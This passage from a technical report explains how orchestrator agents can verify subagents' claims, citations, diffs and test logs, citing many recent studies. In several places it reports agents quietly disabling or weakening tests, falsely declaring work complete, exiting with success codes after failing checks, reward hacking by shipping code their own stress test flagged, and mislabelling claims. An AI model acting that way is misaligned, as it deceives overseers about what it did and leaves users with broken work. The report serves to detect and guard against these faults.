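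| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Calculate the similarity again | A program if there is a fixed formula, otherwise a model |

Measurements and citations correspond roughly to observed claims, while inferences and analogies correspond to inferred ones. Each check marks a claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable. A claim is unverifiable if no one could check it, for example because the check did not finish within the time limit.

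The checks on measurements and citations are deterministic, so the same claim and source always give the same result. If a model has to judge an inference, its verdict may change between runs. Kadaboina notes that commercial models do not give identical answers even at the settings that should minimize variation. For each inference a model judges, the record therefore keeps the model's inputs and verdict so an auditor can repeat the check and compare the results.

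In Kadaboina's main example, an agent decides that an insurance applicant qualifies for a certain price tier. The first claim records the applicant's debt ratio, credit score and claims history, and a program compares these with the applicant's file. The second quotes the company's pricing policy, and a program confirms that the policy contains those words. The third applies the pricing rule to the applicant's figures, and a rule engine can repeat that step exactly. None of these checks shows whether the rule is sensible.

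For a citation, "verified" means only that the source contains the excerpt, not that the excerpt supports the claim. The checker must reject a citation if the source has changed at all since the agent read it, even if the excerpt is still there. If an analogy comes without a similarity score, it passes as long as the program can calculate one, however low. Kadaboina advises regulated companies not to accept those results.

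The first version of the format does not cover inferences that combine claims from several agents. For orchestrators, this is a larger gap, because making such inferences is much of what they do. Kadaboina verified the format's record-keeping rules on small formal models but did not test whether agents choose the right claim type.

### Asking for the format and enforcing it

The simplest way to get such a report is to ask for it in the prompt. *Sequential subagents* suggests asking for at most five claims, each with a URL and the exact passage that supports it. But a subagent can ignore the prompt. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) told models to tag each factual claim as tool output, inference, an outside source, an absence of results, or one of two other kinds. About 92% of Claude's responses complied, compared with 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from models with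 public weights.

A stricter method is to use a schema, which formally describes the fields a message must have. A program checks each message against the schema before the orchestrator reads it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends schemas over free text for all handoffs between agents. In an evidence-carrying report, the program could reject an observed claim with no evidence, an inferred claim with no premises, or a premise number that matches no claim. If the harness runs this check before the subagent stops, the subagent can fix the report while the work is still in its context.

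*Experiments in Agentic AI, Part III* describes Harvey's system for writing about themes in Beatles lyrics. At first, a research agent passed on free-text notes, and later agents paraphrased the quotations or reused claims that a reviewer had flagged. Harvey replaced the notes with JSON items that have enforced fields for the quotation, song, theme and task. The system ignores anything it cannot parse, and a research agent that finds nothing returns an empty list. A validator agent then compares the draft with these items. In the published run, it removed two quotations that the draft had credited to "Julia" instead of "Baby's in Black".

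A schema guarantees that a field has something in it, but not that the contents are true. The final text from the same run accurately quotes two lines from "Yer Blues" but credits them to "For No One". The validator compares the draft with the evidence items and not with the lyrics, so it would miss any mistake already in an item. *Maat* acknowledges the same limit in its own rules, which can reject only the errors that break one of them.

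A schema also has to let a subagent complete the report honestly, because Guo and colleagues found hidden failures when models had to answer in a set format. It should accept "not checked" as a complete answer, as Harvey's system accepts an empty list. *Sequential subagents* also treats a partial result as valid if the subagent states exactly what remains to be done.

### Do models label their own claims correctly?

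No published experiment appears to have measured how often agents correctly mark the claims in their own reports as observed or inferred. Basu comes closest, but the compliance rates measure only how often the tags were present, not how often they were correct. In a separate test, Basu planted inferences presented as tool output, and the system caught 82.3% of them. The system also compares claims with tool results, so that figure doesn't measure the tags alone. Basu adds that a dishonest model could defeat the tagging by marking everything as tool output.

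Agents can label their work very accurately when the label has a clear test. *AutoformBench* (2026) had agents write mathematics in Lean, a language in which a program can check every proof, and compared their final reports of "solved" or "unsolved" with an independent grader's verdicts. The two matched in 2,959 of 2,969 cases, and all ten errors were false claims of success. The distinction between observed and inferred claims is less clear, and no program can decide it for the agent.

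To label a claim correctly, a model also has to know where the information came from. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested six open models on word pairs. The researchers supplied the second word in some pairs, and the model made it up in others. When asked immediately where the second word came from, the models always recognized their own. When asked after a block of pairs, they correctly identified the source of 66% of the supplied words and 48% of their own, where guessing would give 50%. These models are older and weaker than current ones, but a subagent writing its report at the end of a long job faces a similar delay.

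Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied how models identify the source of their answers. Four models read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then reported whether the answer came from the document or their own knowledge. Replacing the document after the model had answered never changed the report, even though the model could read the new document. But the report changed every time the researchers replaced the internal state left over from answering with the state from a run that had used the other source. In this simple setting, the models reported a source without going back to check it. A source label that a subagent adds at the end of its work may likewise come from such leftover state, so it is no substitute for reopening the file.

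An orchestrator cannot tell from a claim's wording where the subagent got it. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out that a model can produce equally plausible text whether it has just read a fact or learned it in training.

An orchestrator can reasonably trust some of a subagent's labels more than others. It risks little by believing a subagent that marks a claim "inferred" or "not checked", because it will then check the claim more closely. It would check a claim marked "observed" less closely, so it should accept that label only if the attached evidence shows what the claim states.

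## How can quotations and links be checked?

When a subagent marks a research claim as observed, the evidence is usually a quotation and a link. An orchestrator can check them in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | Who can run it | What it catches | What still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Plain code | Invented and dead addresses | A real page about something else |
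| Does the quotation occur in the page? | Plain code | Invented or altered quotations | A real quotation that doesn't support the claim |
| Does the passage support the claim? | A small model or the orchestrator | Added details, stronger wording, wider scope | An accurate account of a source that is wrong |
| Is the source reliable? | The orchestrator, or a subagent that can search | Content farms, outdated pages | An error that many sources repeat |

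### Does the link open?

A program can check a link by requesting the page and reading the status code the server returns. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, did this for links from ten models and research agents, all from 2025 or earlier. They counted any code in the 400s or 500s as a failure except 403 ("forbidden"), which servers often send to programs even when people can open the page. They then looked up each failed address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed. If there was none, the model had probably made up the address, although the archive misses some real pages.

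Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. About two thirds of the failed links from OpenAI's research agent led to pages that had once existed. Most of the failed links from Google's agent had no archived copy.

Agents can check their links themselves before they report. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a link checker and let them replace bad links, the failure rate fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The checker could not classify another 10% to 20% of links because of paywalls, timeouts and blocked requests. The researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, and 89% were live or merely blocked.

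References without a link are harder to check, because a program has to look them up in a database. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automated lookup agreed with human labels on only 46% of a sample, partly because it could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from its databases. The same problem arose with court cases in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), where 132 correct citations in the test set returned no result. A "not found" result is therefore a reason to look further, as is a link that the checker could not classify.

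### Does the quotation occur in the page?

Once the harness has the text of the page, plain code can search it for the quotation. A strict search rejects many genuine quotations, because pages contain curly quotation marks, line breaks and footnote numbers that a model may change or leave out when it copies a sentence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on questions about medical guidelines and accepted a quotation if it passed any of these tests:

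1. **Exact:** the quotation occurs in the source character for character.
2. **Normalized:** it occurs there after the program has cleaned up both texts. The program converts them to lower case, replaces curly quotation marks and long dashes with plain ones, reduces each run of spaces or line breaks to one space, and removes reference numbers, bullets and table markup.
3. **Elided:** the quotation contains an ellipsis, and the pieces on either side occur in the source in the same order. The program ignores pieces shorter than ten characters, and at least two longer ones must remain.

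The second test keeps full stops, commas and most other punctuation, because "1.5 mg" would match "15 mg" if the program deleted every mark.

The third test can pass a quotation that reverses the meaning of its source. Suppose a page contains the sentence "The drug did not reduce deaths among patients over sixty." The quotation "The drug did ... reduce deaths among patients over sixty" passes, because both pieces are long enough and in the right order. A safer checker would limit the gap between the pieces and show the orchestrator the omitted words.

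Approximate matching has a similar weakness. PDF text often contains broken words and stray characters, so *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS* (2026) scores similar passages when an exact search fails, and accepts the best one if it scores at least 0.8. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which compares new research papers with earlier ones, accepts a quotation with a confidence score above 0.6. It measures similarity as 2M/T, where M is the number of matching words and T is the total number of words in both texts. If a subagent drops "not" from the sentence about the drug, M is 9 and T is 10 + 9, so the similarity is 18/19, or about 0.95. This score is useful for finding where a quotation came from, but the checker should then pass on the source's wording instead of the subagent's.

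A checker can also miss a genuine quotation. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals and found 90.1% of them. Some of the rest were genuine but didn't match because the database had put a backslash before each quotation mark or stored the text in a different field.

Most current models copy quotations accurately. Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models. For 11 of them, at least 94% of each model's quotations passed, including all 1,065 from Claude Opus 5. For the other three, which were smaller models and included Claude Haiku 4.5, between 66% and 79% passed.

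### Pages that change or need a login

The checker needs the text that the subagent read, but may not be able to get it from the live page. News sites edit their articles, some pages require a login, and academic publishers often refuse automated requests. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, 7% to 17% of links returned a 403 error, depending on the model, and most of these links were to publishers.

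The harness can avoid this problem by saving each page when the subagent reads it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) checked citations against the pages saved in each run's log instead of fetching them again, so paywalls and later edits could not affect the result.

The saved copy can be identified by a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing one letter of the file produces a different string. The report then needs the quotation, the address, the time of reading and the hash. Before searching for the quotation, the checker recalculates the hash of the saved copy and confirms that it has the right text by matching the result to the hash in the report.

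Comparing that hash with the live page is less useful, because a new advertisement changes the hash even if the quoted sentence is still there. Pramana's rule against changed sources would therefore reject many good citations. A matching hash also doesn't prove that the website ever showed the text, so the harness should save the page and calculate the hash itself.

### An exact quotation behind a wrong claim

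Suppose an orchestrator wants to know whether it could use small, cheap models as research subagents if it gave them a link checker. A subagent returns this:

```
Claim (observed): Giving a model a link checker cuts its bad links
to under 1%.
Quotation: "reduce non-resolving citation URLs by 6–79× to under 1%"
Source: saved copy of the paper, abstract
```

The source is the paper by Rao and colleagues. The link opens and the quotation is exact, but the original sentence continues, "though effectiveness depends on the model's tool-use competence". The researchers also tested a small model, GPT-5 nano, which called the link checker but kept proposing addresses that the checker had already flagged. At the end, 7.5% of its links were still bad. Based on the quotation, the orchestrator would decide to use small models, although the paper's only evidence about a model that small suggests otherwise.

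A program can reduce this risk by extending every quotation to the full sentence and adding the sentences on either side. Here the full sentence would have been enough. In other papers the qualifier might be in a footnote or ten pages later, where only someone who reads further will find it.

People make the same kind of mistake. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that justified holding three focus groups by citing studies that supposedly recommended that number. One of those studies had only counted how many groups other researchers held. The researchers who did that study later examined 205 articles that cited it and found that about half had turned its description into a recommendation.

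### Does the passage support the claim?

Plain code cannot determine whether a passage supports a claim, so most systems use a support judge, a model that reads both and picks a label such as "full", "partial" or "no support". The judge's instructions should rule out some easy mistakes. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its judge to preserve every condition, date and denominator, not to treat a page that failed to load as a contradiction, and to decide separately whether the source supports the claim and whether the claim is true.

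The most common problem is a claim that contains more detail than its quotation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the quotation confirmed only the dose and purpose, not the starting time. Added details like this accounted for 347 of its 401 shortfalls in support. Another 40 overstated the strength of a recommendation, and 9 applied a recommendation to a broader group of patients than the quotation supported.

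GPT-5.4 fully supported 75.6% of its claims, partly because it wrote shorter sentences. Asking for quotations that cover every point of a claim improved most models' results. Splitting or rewriting a claim before checking it, as *Understanding before verifying* (2026) does, also helps because one sentence may combine several claims, including some that the source was never meant to support.

The judge's reliability depends on the material. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, agreed closely with two of the researchers on 70 cases. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.86 with one and 0.81 with the other. But the judge only had to compare a sentence with short quotations. In *GANDR* (2026), a judge assigned one of four labels to legal claims and matched law-trained annotators only 45.8% of the time. The judge and annotators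 often agreed that a claim lacked support but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Legal sources are difficult partly because a judge may accept a passage that is on the same topic but doesn't support the specific point, as *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) warns.

Human labels are not a perfect standard either. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and human assessors gave the same label, out of three possible, to 56% of cited sentences. The humans chose "no support" about twice as often as GPT-4o did. Another person who carefully reassessed 537 cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the original assessors.

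Newer models are better at judging whether a citation is correct. The eight models tested by Liu and colleagues, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on F1, which combines how many cases a model finds with how often it is right, and has a maximum of 1. They were much worse at naming the error, with scores of 0.28 to 0.53 for claims that generalized too far. An orchestrator mostly needs to know whether a citation is correct, but the test made that fairly easy to judge. The researchers wrote most of the incorrect citations themselves, and in nearly half of them the passage contained nothing that supported the claim.

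*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave eight judges a harder test, a long report with so many planted false claims and misleading citations that the sources supported only 18.4% of the cited claims. The judges caught about 86% of the subtlest changes and nearly all of the obvious ones, but they also wrongly rejected between 18% and 47% of the good citations. The most expensive judge cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but the differences in their F1 scores were within the margin of error, so a small model is a reasonable choice, at least for a first pass.

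The number of wrong rejections depends on how many citations are good. GPT-5.4-mini rejected 18% of the good citations, and its published scores imply that it accepted about 14% of the bad ones. At those rates, the model would reject about 15 good citations and 17 bad ones in a report with 80 good and 20 bad. Nearly half of its rejections would be wrong, so the orchestrator should read the cited passage before discarding the claim.

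### Is the source reliable?

A claim can match its source exactly and still be false if the source is wrong. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its research agents chose pages written to rank well in search engines over more authoritative academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped.

Plain code can do simple checks, such as flagging old pages or rejecting sites on a list, but a list doesn't help with an unfamiliar site. Otherwise, the orchestrator has to use judgment or send another subagent to look for independent confirmation. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), which studies agents misled by false documents, gives a prompt for finding such confirmation. The prompt instructs a model to search for the claim's specific figures, dates and named studies, check the publisher, and distrust the document's own address, because fake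 documents often have plausible addresses. It also instructs the model not to call a claim false merely because the model doesn't recognize it.

This check takes the most work of the four because it can require as much searching as the original task. It can also confirm a false claim when many pages copy the same mistake, since ten articles based on one press release amount to only one source.

### How accurate are citations in practice?

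Researchers have used machine-checked quotations for several years. GopherCite, a 2022 DeepMind model, backed its answers with verbatim quotations. According to Leung and colleagues, a second model scored whether each quotation supported the claim, and those scores were the training reward. ALCE, a 2023 benchmark, tested the citations in models' answers. According to Rao and colleagues, even the best models lacked complete citation support half the time.

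In debate experiments in 2023 and 2024, two debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Software marked the quotations that appeared in the story. A debater could still quote selectively, but an opponent who knew the story could quote what was left out. An orchestrator with a report from only one subagent has no opponent to supply the missing quotations.

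The widest recent comparison, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on writing research reports with web links. The table shows its results for the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alongside those of three other studies.

| Measure | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Links that open | Ten models and agents from 2025 or earlier (Rao and colleagues) | 82–95% |
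| Links that open | 11 models writing research reports (Onweller and colleagues) | 94–100% |
| Cited pages on the right topic | The same 11 models | 81–96% |
| Cited statements that the page supports | The same 11 models | 39–77% |
| Statements that their citations support | Three open-source research systems (Hirsch and colleagues) | 7–59% |
| Claims that attached quotations fully support | 14 models given medical guidelines (Zhang and colleagues) | 13–78% |

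Most links now work and lead to relevant pages, but this is little evidence that a claim is right. Cited sources support the claims much less often, though the measured rates probably understate the models' accuracy. Onweller and colleagues counted uncertain cases as failures, and when a citation came at the end of a passage, they applied it to every uncited sentence before it. They also used a model as the judge, and later tests by Leung and colleagues, from the same company, showed that such judges reject many good citations. The 7% figure comes from a system that ran entirely on a small model, which often attached invented statistics to real sources.

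Longer searches made citations less accurate. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls an agent could make from 2 to 150. The share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, though nearly all the links still opened and led to relevant pages. A strict judge would lower all of these figures but would not alone explain the fall. The researchers suspect that models mix up their sources more as they collect more of them. If so, an orchestrator may get better citations by giving each subagent a narrow question and few pages to read.

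### Citing while reading or afterward

A subagent can attach evidence while the source is still in its context, or another agent can add citations once the report is finished. In Anthropic's Research system, a citation agent adds them at the end.

Adding citations late lets the agent work from the final wording, including anything the orchestrator changed. It can also recover evidence that the writer left out. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, and it found full support for 316 more of Opus 5's claims, raising the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. However, the agent may find a passage that the claim did not come from, or settle for one that is merely similar. Onweller and colleagues mention a 2025 comparison of the two approaches that found a trade-off between how many claims get a citation and how many of the citations are correct.

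Hirsch and colleagues measured errors in evidence as it passed between agents. In AI-Q, a research system from Nvidia, searchers copy snippets from web pages, researchers write notes based on several pages, and an orchestrator writes the report. Only 3.8% of the snippets had errors, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes. Most of the errors in the notes were statements that the researcher's own material did not fully support. Even so, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports started with the orchestrator, usually because it left out citations or relied on uncited material. In another system, MS-Agent, the final report sometimes cited the ID of an agent's notes instead of a source.

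The researchers then gave AI-Q's orchestrator the snippets instead of the notes. The share of statements that their citations supported rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the share of citations that supported their statements rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Report quality did not fall. Simply telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information worked nearly as well (69.6% and 91.0%). The test covered only 50 questions, and the standard errors were between 2 and 4 points, so some of the improvement may be due to chance.

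No one has directly compared having subagents attach source passages with using a citation agent like Anthropic's, but a system can do both. The orchestrator can check a subagent's passage before acting on the claim, and the citation agent can later check whether the passage still supports the sentence in the final report.

### Pointers into a supplied document

Some interfaces don't require a model to copy quotations. According to Onweller and colleagues, Anthropic's citations feature returns structured references that give character positions in the source documents. Software can use these positions to extract and display a passage, such as characters 1,204 to 1,310 of document 3. Zhang and colleagues describe LongCite, which trains models to cite supporting sentences by number instead.

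With a valid pointer, the quoted words always match the document. This would help most with weaker models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 31% of its quotations wrong when it had to type them out. A pointer doesn't guarantee that the passage supports the claim, because the model still selects the passage. Pointing to whole sentences would have kept the qualifier in the example about link checkers, but would miss a qualifier in the next sentence.

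Software can protect source names in the same way. Harvey had the program attach the song and album to each set of lyrics before splitting it into passages, which eliminated one type of wrong attribution. A model still filled in the song's name in each evidence item, which may be how the lines from "Yer Blues" were attributed to another song.

Pointers also need support from the harness. A position is only correct for one version of a document, because adding a character at the top shifts everything after it. The orchestrator therefore needs the same saved copy that the subagent used. A subagent that browses the web can use an interface that returns pointers only if the harness supplies each page as a document. The pointers are also separate from the answer's text, so a harness that returns only the text to the orchestrator will lose them.

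## How can diffs, test logs and command output be checked?

Coding subagents mostly support their claims with diffs, test logs and the output of other commands. A diff shows which lines changed between two versions of the code, but not whether the new code works. Someone also still has to decide whether the edits meet the goal, as Dolezal notes in *Git with the times* (2026). A genuine log shows that a command printed certain text at one moment, on one version of the code and one machine. Rerunning the command on the delivered code shows what that code does now.

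### Checking a diff

The orchestrator should take the diff from the repository instead of relying on a copy in the report. Git, the program that most projects use to keep track of their code, saves each version as a commit and identifies it by a hash. Suppose an orchestrator has sent a subagent to replace the calls to `legacyAuthorize`. The work began at commit 4e1f9a2, and the subagent delivered commit d02b6e8. This command lists every file that differs between them:

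`git diff --name-only 4e1f9a2 d02b6e8`

Vercel's *Package the proof*, a lesson on building a coding workflow from subagents, recommends comparing this list with the files the subagent reported changing. It also recommends comparing the reported files with those in the specification and following up on any unexpected ones. A program can make both comparisons.

Reviewing a diff takes judgment, and the diff doesn't show what else depends on the changed lines. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents sequences of 20 requests, each building on the agent's code from the previous one. Hidden tests graded every step. For nine of the ten models, the most common new failure was breaking something that had worked before. In one case, an agent decided that it had no earlier behavior to preserve, redesigned code from its eighth request, and broke two of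 that request's tests.

### What a usable log contains

Vercel requires the exact command, the exit code and the output for every check. A log also needs the commit and the environment, or the orchestrator cannot tell what the command ran on. For the `legacyAuthorize` job, a hypothetical log might look like this:

```
Command:      npm test
Exit code:    0
Output:       214 passed, 0 failed, 3 skipped
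              (full output in logs/test-2.txt)
Commit:       a91c3f7, no uncommitted changes
Environment:  Linux, Node 22.11, packages as in package-lock.json
```

A program returns a number called an exit code when it stops, and 0 normally means success. The exit code is weak evidence without the output, because some test commands return 0 when they find no tests to run. If the output shows that the number of passing tests is above zero, some tests did run.

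The exact command can also explain a misleading exit code. If a subagent runs `npm test | tail -20` to see only the last 20 lines, most shells return the exit code of `tail`, which succeeds even when the tests fail. The exit code also has to come from the tests, not from the agent's own process. *The agent said it ran the checks* (Sarajčić, 2026) reports that the coding agent Codex could exit with 0 after using up its allowed attempts to pass the required checks.

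A log should also show whether the command finished. Pramana marks a claim as unverifiable if its check did not finish, but many agent setups count an unfinished check as a pass, as Zafar points out in *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (2026). If the tests time out, for example, the log contains no failures and the agent reports success.

The environment includes the operating system, the installed packages and any settings the code reads. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether a test would pass anywhere or passed only because of a package on the subagent's machine. Cuadron and Gupta stored each project and its packages in a container image, a file that holds everything needed to run the code, and identified the image by its hash. A log that includes such a hash lets someone repeat the command under nearly the same conditions.

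### A pass that later edits undid

The log above comes from commit a91c3f7, but the subagent delivered d02b6e8. The orchestrator can see what changed in between:

`git diff --stat a91c3f7 d02b6e8`

Suppose the tested commit and the delivered commit differ by six lines in `src/auth/authorize.ts`, the file that contains the new function. The subagent ran the tests, then edited the function that all 17 calls now use, and did not rerun them. "All tests pass" was true of the earlier commit but may be false of the delivered one. If the log had no commit field, the orchestrator would have had no reason to suspect a problem. If the subagent had changed only a comment after running the tests, the orchestrator could reasonably have accepted the result.

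Later edits often break working code. In 23% to 43% of the attempts that Cuadron and Gupta recorded, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had previously passed. The test usually belonged to one of the agent's own earlier requests. Agents also resume editing after declaring a task complete, as Chattopadhyay (2026) found in *Your Wish Is My Commit* by repeatedly asking Codex and Claude Code to improve the same code. The repeated requests invited those edits, but an orchestrator's follow-up messages to a subagent may do the same.

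The harness can ensure that a test log matches the submitted code by saving a commit, testing that commit, and rejecting any report whose log comes from a different commit. It needs to commit before testing because a commit hash doesn't cover uncommitted edits. Sarajčić recommends a stop hook, a script that the harness runs when the agent tries to finish. If the checks fail, the agent receives the results and has to keep working. This ensures that the tests run after the agent's last edit, but not that the tests are good.

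An orchestrator that reruns the tests should do so in a fresh copy of the delivered commit, created with, for example, `git worktree add ../check d02b6e8`. The subagent's own folder may contain uncommitted files without which the tests would fail.

A rerun can still differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the subagent's work. Some programs give slightly different results each time. Zafar describes a study by Xinya Du in which Claude Code had to repair a script that trains a small language model. The grader reran each repaired script for 2,500 steps and accepted it if the model's error fell between 1.361 and 1.511, the range for the script without the bug. All 162 repairs passed. Outside services can also disappear. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, dropped two tasks from an experiment because a server that supplied necessary software no longer existed. And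 some commands, such as those that change a live database, are unsafe to repeat.

### When "all tests pass" is true but misleading

Tests can pass on the right commit while the work is still wrong. The table gives the main ways this happens.

| What happened | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The subagent deleted a failing test | Compare the number of tests with the number before the work began |
| It marked a test to be skipped | Look for skipped tests in the output |
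| It weakened a test, for example by accepting any answer | Read the diff of the test files |
| It ran only some of the tests | Read the command |
| No test covers the requirement | Write a test from the requirement |
| The tests pass without the requested change | Check for the change itself |

Subagents sometimes do these things knowingly. In the real coding sessions that Transluce examined, some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then quietly disabled them.

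An orchestrator can catch deleted, skipped and weakened tests by running the original ones. In the fresh copy, `git checkout 4e1f9a2 -- tests/` restores the test files from before the subagent started. A failure shows the orchestrator which test changes need an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the subagent did anything wrong, because some tasks are supposed to change what the tests expect.

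Missing test coverage is harder to detect, and it appears to be common. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Submissions that followed a passing run still failed the hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions. Those figures imply a failure rate of about 9% for submissions without a passing run, so a clean log was almost no evidence that the agent had met the requirement. The researchers say this is because agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". An agent that misunderstands a request will usually write the same misunderstanding into its tests.

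Some of the hidden tests may have been unfair. A model that classified the failures flagged a third of them as possibly caused by a test that was broken, ambiguous or stricter than the request, although this was before a second model reran those cases. The agent's own tests could not be expected to catch such failures, so a passing run may be somewhat stronger evidence than the results indicate.

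In the same study, Cuadron and Gupta kept a hidden test only if it failed on the code before the developers' change and passed afterward. An orchestrator can likewise check a subagent's new tests by running them on the old commit. A test that passes there too may help prevent later mistakes, but it is not evidence that the subagent added anything.

Even good behavioral tests can pass when the agent hasn't done the job. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies migrations, in which an agent moves a whole project to different technology while keeping its behavior the same. An agent can pass every behavioral test by copying the old implementation, so the benchmark separately checks that the migration took place. For the `legacyAuthorize` job, the equivalent check is to search for remaining calls to the old function, since the tests would also pass if the subagent had changed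 nothing.

Asking another agent whether the code is correct did not work well as a substitute. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review equal numbers of correct and incorrect implementations, and the models were right 53% of the time. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models accepted 77% to 95% of the incorrect code, while the GPT models rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. The incorrect examples were hard to recognize because each was code an agent had submitted as finished.

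When a check fails, the orchestrator should pass on the details. For the two models tested this way, one round of feedback that named the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three rounds that reported only that verification had failed.

### Moved code and rewritten code

A diff is much better evidence for some changes than for others. The experiments in assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* concern refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does. Agents received a finished refactor of code from Oakridge, a production codebase, and the log of the session in which it was supposedly written and approved. The experimenters had removed one check on the program's behavior. A hidden test failed until the agent put the check back.

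| Code that the agents verified | Sessions in which they restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new files | 36 of 36 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| Oakridge #146, a real change that had shipped with a check missing | 0 of 11 |

When a change only moves code, almost every line deleted from one place reappears in another, so a reviewer can spot a missing line by comparing the two. The log in these sessions showed the old and new code side by side. When a change rewrites code, the deleted and added lines don't match, so the reviewer has to work out everything the old code did and look for each behavior in the new code. A dropped check is easy to miss because nothing in the new code points to it.

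Length alone doesn't explain the difference, because agents did about as badly on the 693-line rewrite (12%) as on the one four times as long (11%). The rewrite with matching rules suggests that the lack of matching lines was the cause. But the sessions did not isolate that factor, and the versions may have differed in other ways that made the missing check easier or harder to notice.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Twelve models worked on the long rewrite, three on the moved code and two on the matching rules. In 23 of the 74 sessions on the long rewrite, the missing check belonged to a new fix instead of the old behavior, and no agent restored it. Without those sessions, the rate is 8 of 51, or 16%. The experiment didn't let agents on Oakridge #146 edit the files they needed for a correct repair, so the zero there does not measure how many noticed the problem. Ten of the 11 still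 declared that refactor complete. All of the code came from one codebase, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere, but the gap between 36 of 36 and 8 of 74 is too large to attribute to chance.

An orchestrator can therefore learn a lot from a diff that moves code, but it should not accept a rewrite just because the diff looks sensible. It could require the subagent to list each check in the old code and the line that replaces it. The 11 successes with matching rules suggest that this might help, although in those cases the code itself had the matching structure. A subagent that forgot a check could also leave it off the list.

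Running the old and new programs on the same inputs avoids having to match lines. intertwingly's *Partly in the Right* (2026) describes how the software company 37signals replaced part of a terminal screensaver with 47,674 lines of new code. A script ran both versions for all 37 visual effects and compared their output, error messages and exit codes. Such a comparison can reveal a missing check only if one of the inputs triggers that check. It also can't reveal that a new fix is missing, because the old program doesn't have the fix either.

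### Verification without the agent's account

Sun and colleagues' Agent-as-a-Verifier system applies several of these checks to a finished agent run. It starts with the task description, the transcript, the agent's final answer and a copy of the files the agent delivered.

1. Ordinary software turns each recorded tool call into a claim and links it by hash to the call and its result. A model adds the agent's other claims, notes which ones depend on which, and finishes with a claim about the delivered work. It does this before any check runs, so the results cannot affect which claims it picks.
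2. Another model writes the requirements for the delivered work. It sees the task description and basic information about the starting files, but not the transcript, the claims, the answer or the finished files. This prevents the agent from narrowing the goal to "the provided tests pass". A critic then looks for wrong work that would meet the requirements and for correct work that would fail them, and the system revises the requirements if the critic finds any.
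3. For each requirement, one model proposes a check, a second runs it, and a third reviews whether the check ran properly and was sufficient.
4. Ordinary software combines the results into a verdict. A crash, a timeout or an unfinished review never counts as a pass.

The system distinguishes record evidence, which comes from the transcript, from world evidence, which comes from the delivered files and programs. A transcript can show that the agent ran a command, but not whether the delivered program does what is required. If only record evidence supports the final claim, the verdict is "unverified".

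An orchestrator can adopt the second step with little effort. Because it wrote the subagent's task, it can list the requirements for finished work before it reads the report.

One run shows how requirements from the task can catch what tests miss. The agent had to write a fast function that finds the largest eigenvalue, λ, of a small matrix, *A*, and a matching vector, *v*. The task required *Av* = λ*v*, apart from small rounding errors. The agent's function passed the official tests, which tried one fixed matrix of each size, and a separate speed test, which discarded the answers without checking them.

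The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that made the function fail. For matrices with two rows, the function calculated one entry of *v* by subtracting the matrix's top-left entry from λ. For this matrix, both numbers were about −5.4 × 10²³, and their true difference was less than 1. At that size, the numbers a computer can store are about 67 million apart, so the subtraction gave exactly zero. As a result, the second entry of *Av* was 0.53, while the second entry of λ*v* was 0.

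Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent satisfied the tests instead of the task. The fault could also have been an ordinary numerical bug, but one of the agent's own stress tests had reported a failure of the same requirement, and the agent delivered the code anyway.

### How well the verifier worked

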